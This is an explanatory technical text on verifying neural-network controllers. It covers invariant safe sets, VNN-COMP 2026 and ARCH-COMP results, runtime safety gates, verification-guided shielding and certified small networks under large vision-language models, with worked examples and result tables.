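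For the braking network above, S can be every state in which the distance is at least 3.5v. In one second, the speed falls to 0.75v and the car covers 0.875v. At least 2.625v remains, which is 3.5 times the new speed, so the new state is also in S. This calculation covers unlimited time and every starting state in S, including those for which the step-by-step method failed after nine seconds.

Finding S is the hard part. For more complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to represent S and then check it with a verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind called cersyve. For every state in a bounded space, the verifier has to show that the learned set excludes violations and that the system can't leave the set. The tasks have two to six state variables,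 and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, even though they include the system's dynamics and its policy.

Another benchmark uses a Lyapunov function to prove that a neural controller stabilises a quadrotor. It replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier has to handle only ReLU units. A successful proof therefore shows that the controller stabilises this learned model. Extending the result to a real quadrotor would still require a bound on the difference between the two.

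### What verifiers could do in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that tests how well verifiers handle a network by itself. In 2026, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent), proving the required property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

The 138-million-parameter network classifies images, and the task is to check whether small changes to particular pictures could change its answer. These figures therefore don't mean that engineers can verify a controller of that size. The control networks are much smaller. Those based on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and the network in the quadrotor benchmark has 275 parameters.

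Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, while three other tools did so 58, 94 and 955 times. The count of 955 was partly due to a late bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

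These errors matter most to developers who keep retraining a network until a verifier accepts it. They may end up with a network that passed only because the verifier made a mistake, just as a planner that keeps submitting routes to a gate may end up with a route that the gate approved by mistake.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems and is not listed among the tools with errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write it over two months. AI can therefore already reduce the work of building a verifier.

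ARCH-COMP is a separate competition that includes closed-loop problems. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER and five other tools on the competition's 2025 suite of 12 problems. The table shows some of CLIPPER's results.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | proved in 0.5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | proved in 3.5 s |
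| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | proved in 79 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | proved in 865 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | specification false; sets calculated in 15 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and calculated the sets of reachable states for the four that are false. The next-best tool, CORA, solved eight problems. No tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems, so the largest systems with a proof had six state variables. Size isn't the only obstacle, since the docking problem has only four state variables.

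The starting sets are small too. In the cruise-control problem, the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind the car in front, and the proof covers five seconds. In the unicycle problem, the starting position varies by 0.05 units in each direction and the heading by 0.01 radians. Covering a square one unit wide would take 400 sets of that size, or about nine hours at 79 seconds each. Adding a one-radian range of headings would bring that to 40,000 sets and more than a month. Fewer, larger sets might be enough, but the overestimate would start out larger in each.

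### One future or all of them

The black-box gate described earlier handled fifteen simulated aircraft with 240 state variables, 40 times as many as the largest system with a proof in this suite. But its task was much easier, because each check simulated a single future from a single known state, with no disturbances. The cruise-control proof covers every combination of starting values within its ranges, and so infinitely many futures. Adding variables makes one simulation somewhat slower, but it can multiply the number of sets a verifier has to follow.

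Neither guarantee includes the other. With a sound gate and a working fallback, the safety proof has no time limit and applies to any network, but it doesn't show what a particular network will do. The cruise-control proof covers only one network for five seconds, but it shows that the network will keep a safe distance during that time without anything correcting its commands.

### The premises applied to a verified policy

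Just as the argument for gates requires every action to pass through the gate (premise 1), offline verification requires that the network that runs is the one engineers verified and that its commands reach the actuators unchanged. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so even a faithful copy may behave slightly differently from the network in the proof, which can change the outcome of a borderline case.

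Offline verification also needs premise 2, an accurate world model, which is easier to get in the benchmarks than on a road. The cruise-control problem has no disturbances. The CLIPPER tests replaced continuous motion with fixed time steps, so a proof doesn't directly cover what happens between steps.

Premise 3 requires accurate information about the state. The cruise-control proof assumes that the network receives the true distances and speeds. If a network uses a camera instead, the verifier needs a model of the images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The benchmark places an image generator in front of the network, so the verifier can work with the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce, which might not include a taxiway covered in snow.

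A verified policy needs no fallback while the proof's assumptions hold, so premise 4 largely does not apply to it. But the system must start in a state that the proof covers. If a fault or an unexpected gust pushes the system outside the proof's assumptions, the proof provides no safe action.

Besides the safety properties of premise 5, offline verification can prove that a policy reaches its goal. This proof lets engineers rule out stalling before deployment, within the limits of the model. Offline verification can also add up the risk across all the branches of a random process.

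Offline verification can also help engineers discover problems sooner. Suppose a new network tends to brake too late in one rare situation. A verifier may produce that situation as a counterexample, and the engineers can retrain the network before anyone drives the car. With a gate alone, they may learn about the problem only when the gate starts refusing commands on the road. Tests can estimate how often the gate will refuse commands, but only for conditions similar to those tested.

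Offline verification does worst on premise 6 because it can't verify a small gate in place of a large policy. The whole network has to be simple enough to verify.

Retraining adds to this difficulty because each new network needs a new proof. For a problem like cruise control, where the proof took half a second, repeating it is easy, and the greater risk is that the new proof fails.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks. The best five networks for one task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of networks analysed was safe for every input, so a developer who required a complete proof could not have deployed any of them.

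### A verified program as the guard

One way to combine the two methods is to verify a simpler program that resembles the network. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), engineers supply a sketch of a program, and a search fills it in so that the program behaves much like the neural policy and satisfies the safety specification. When a candidate fails, the counterexample guides the next attempt.

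The result is a verified program and a set of states, called an inductive invariant, that the system can't leave while the program is in control. Together they form an ordinary gate around the network, with the invariant as the safe set and the program as the fallback.

Unusually, the network helps shape its own fallback. After retraining, the new network may differ more from the old program, and the gate may then correct it more often. Overhead was low in the 2019 experiments.

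### Using the gate only where the proof fails

Corsi and colleagues instead verify as much of the network as they can and use a gate for the rest. They divide the possible inputs into regions and prepare the system as follows:

1. A fast sampling tool sorts the regions into those that seem safe and those that contain unsafe inputs.
2. An exact verifier checks every region that seems safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample.
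3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in one task, into fewer and larger ones. This may enclose some safe inputs, so the gate runs more often than necessary, but it makes the regions quicker to look up.

At runtime, the gate checks the network's action only when the current input falls in an unsafe region. For the many inputs outside such regions, the verifier has already shown offline that the action obeys the rules, so the network can act without a further check.

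In Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, the exact verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a computing cluster. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot relies on local sensors, the researchers skipped exact verification to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. The table shows the range across five networks for each task, with computing time given relative to running the network without a gate.

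| Task | Steps with the gate active | Computing time, gate always active | Computing time, gate active where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

In Particle World, the gate changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions when it was always active, so most of its checks made no difference. Skipping checks saves a lot of time in these tasks because each gate evaluates 1,000 logical formulas. Skipping them would be pointless for the car and the wall, where comparing the distance with v²/10 is probably quicker than looking up a region.

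Turning the gate off also removes a safeguard against verifier errors. If the verifier wrongly approves a region, a gate that stays on could still catch an unsafe action there.

The combined design handles retraining better than offline verification alone. After retraining, the map of safe regions still applies only to the old network, but developers can run the gate everywhere until they have mapped the new one. The system is slower during that time but just as safe.

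### A small verified network under a large model

Current closed-loop verifiers are far from able to handle large models that interpret images and spoken instructions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore divides the policy in two. A large model converts the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines this list with readings from safety sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action.

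The verifier examines only the small network. It looks for regions of sensor readings and list values in which the network never picks a forbidden action. It must consider every list the large model could output, so the result doesn't depend on whether the list describes the scene correctly. A gate covers the remaining regions. The table shows results from simulation.

| Task | Inputs certified as safe | Actions changed by the gate | Success without gate | Success with gate |
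|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

There were no violations with the gate in any of the four tasks, compared with rates of up to 2.7 per cent without it. But the gate can lower the success rate even when it rarely intervenes. With the off-the-shelf model, it changed about one action in 90, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. That model also had more certified inputs than the custom model but needed about nine times as many corrections. How often the gate intervenes depends on where the policy takes the robot, as well as on how much of the input space is certified.

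Corsi and colleagues argue that developers who use only a gate cannot tell before deployment how much the policy will rely on it. Their certificate gives developers an upper limit on the share of time in which the gate might act. The limit is the uncertified share of the inputs multiplied by the policy's peak density, which measures how heavily the policy concentrates on particular inputs. If a policy spread its time evenly over the whole input space, its density would be 1, and the limit would equal the uncertified share.

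The safety certificate is statistical and has a similar weakness. In most tests, the verifier guaranteed with 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region was unsafe. To get the upper limit on the violation rate, multiply that 0.5 per cent by the certified share of the input space and by the peak density of the inputs the policy visits. If a policy spends all its time in a thousandth of the input space, the peak density is at least 1,000. With 80 per cent of inputs certified, the limit is then at least 400 per cent, so it rules out nothing. An optimizer that settled on the few wrongly certified inputs could therefore cause many violations.

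A version of the system also ran on a real robot indoors. In 18 runs with the gate, the robot reached its goal 61 per cent of the time and never collided. Without the gate, it succeeded equally often but collided in 28 per cent of runs. The gate helped, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Developers could replace the large model without repeating the proof if they left the small network unchanged, because the proof covers every list of numbers. If they train the two parts together, the small network also changes and needs a new certificate. The method also works only for dangers the safety sensors can detect. A laser scanner can detect a nearby wall, but it can't identify a glass the robot is about to leave at the edge of a table.

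### Evidence before and during operation

Researchers who work on these methods increasingly think proofs and gates should be used together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on discussions at Shonan Seminar 235, concludes that architecture, testing and verification before deployment complement one another. But they can't guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated, so the paper recommends a Simplex architecture to handle the others.

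In this scheme, the offline work determines what the monitor checks. Engineers derive the monitor's rules from proved properties and use tests to choose thresholds the proofs can't supply, such as how uncertain a perception system may become before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues stress that these thresholds are not formal guarantees. They also warn that a monitor can't check every proved property, because some depend on hidden physical states or on the future.

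Offline verification and runtime monitoring can work together. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for removing space debris, which has to find a suitable place to grip an object and pull it in without a collision. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, then checked the system with both offline proofs and runtime monitors. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Tests on physical hardware also revealed limits in how well the system met requirements that it had seemed to satisfy in simulation.

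Zheng and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce the verification needed after retraining. Engineers can write a contract for each learned component that states the assumptions about its inputs and the guarantees its outputs must meet. If an updated component meets the same contract, they may not need to verify the whole system again. For example, if the proof about the car's braking requires only that the distance reading be accurate to within 1 m, the team can retrain the network that produces the reading and keep the proof. They still have to show that the new network meets the 1 m limit.
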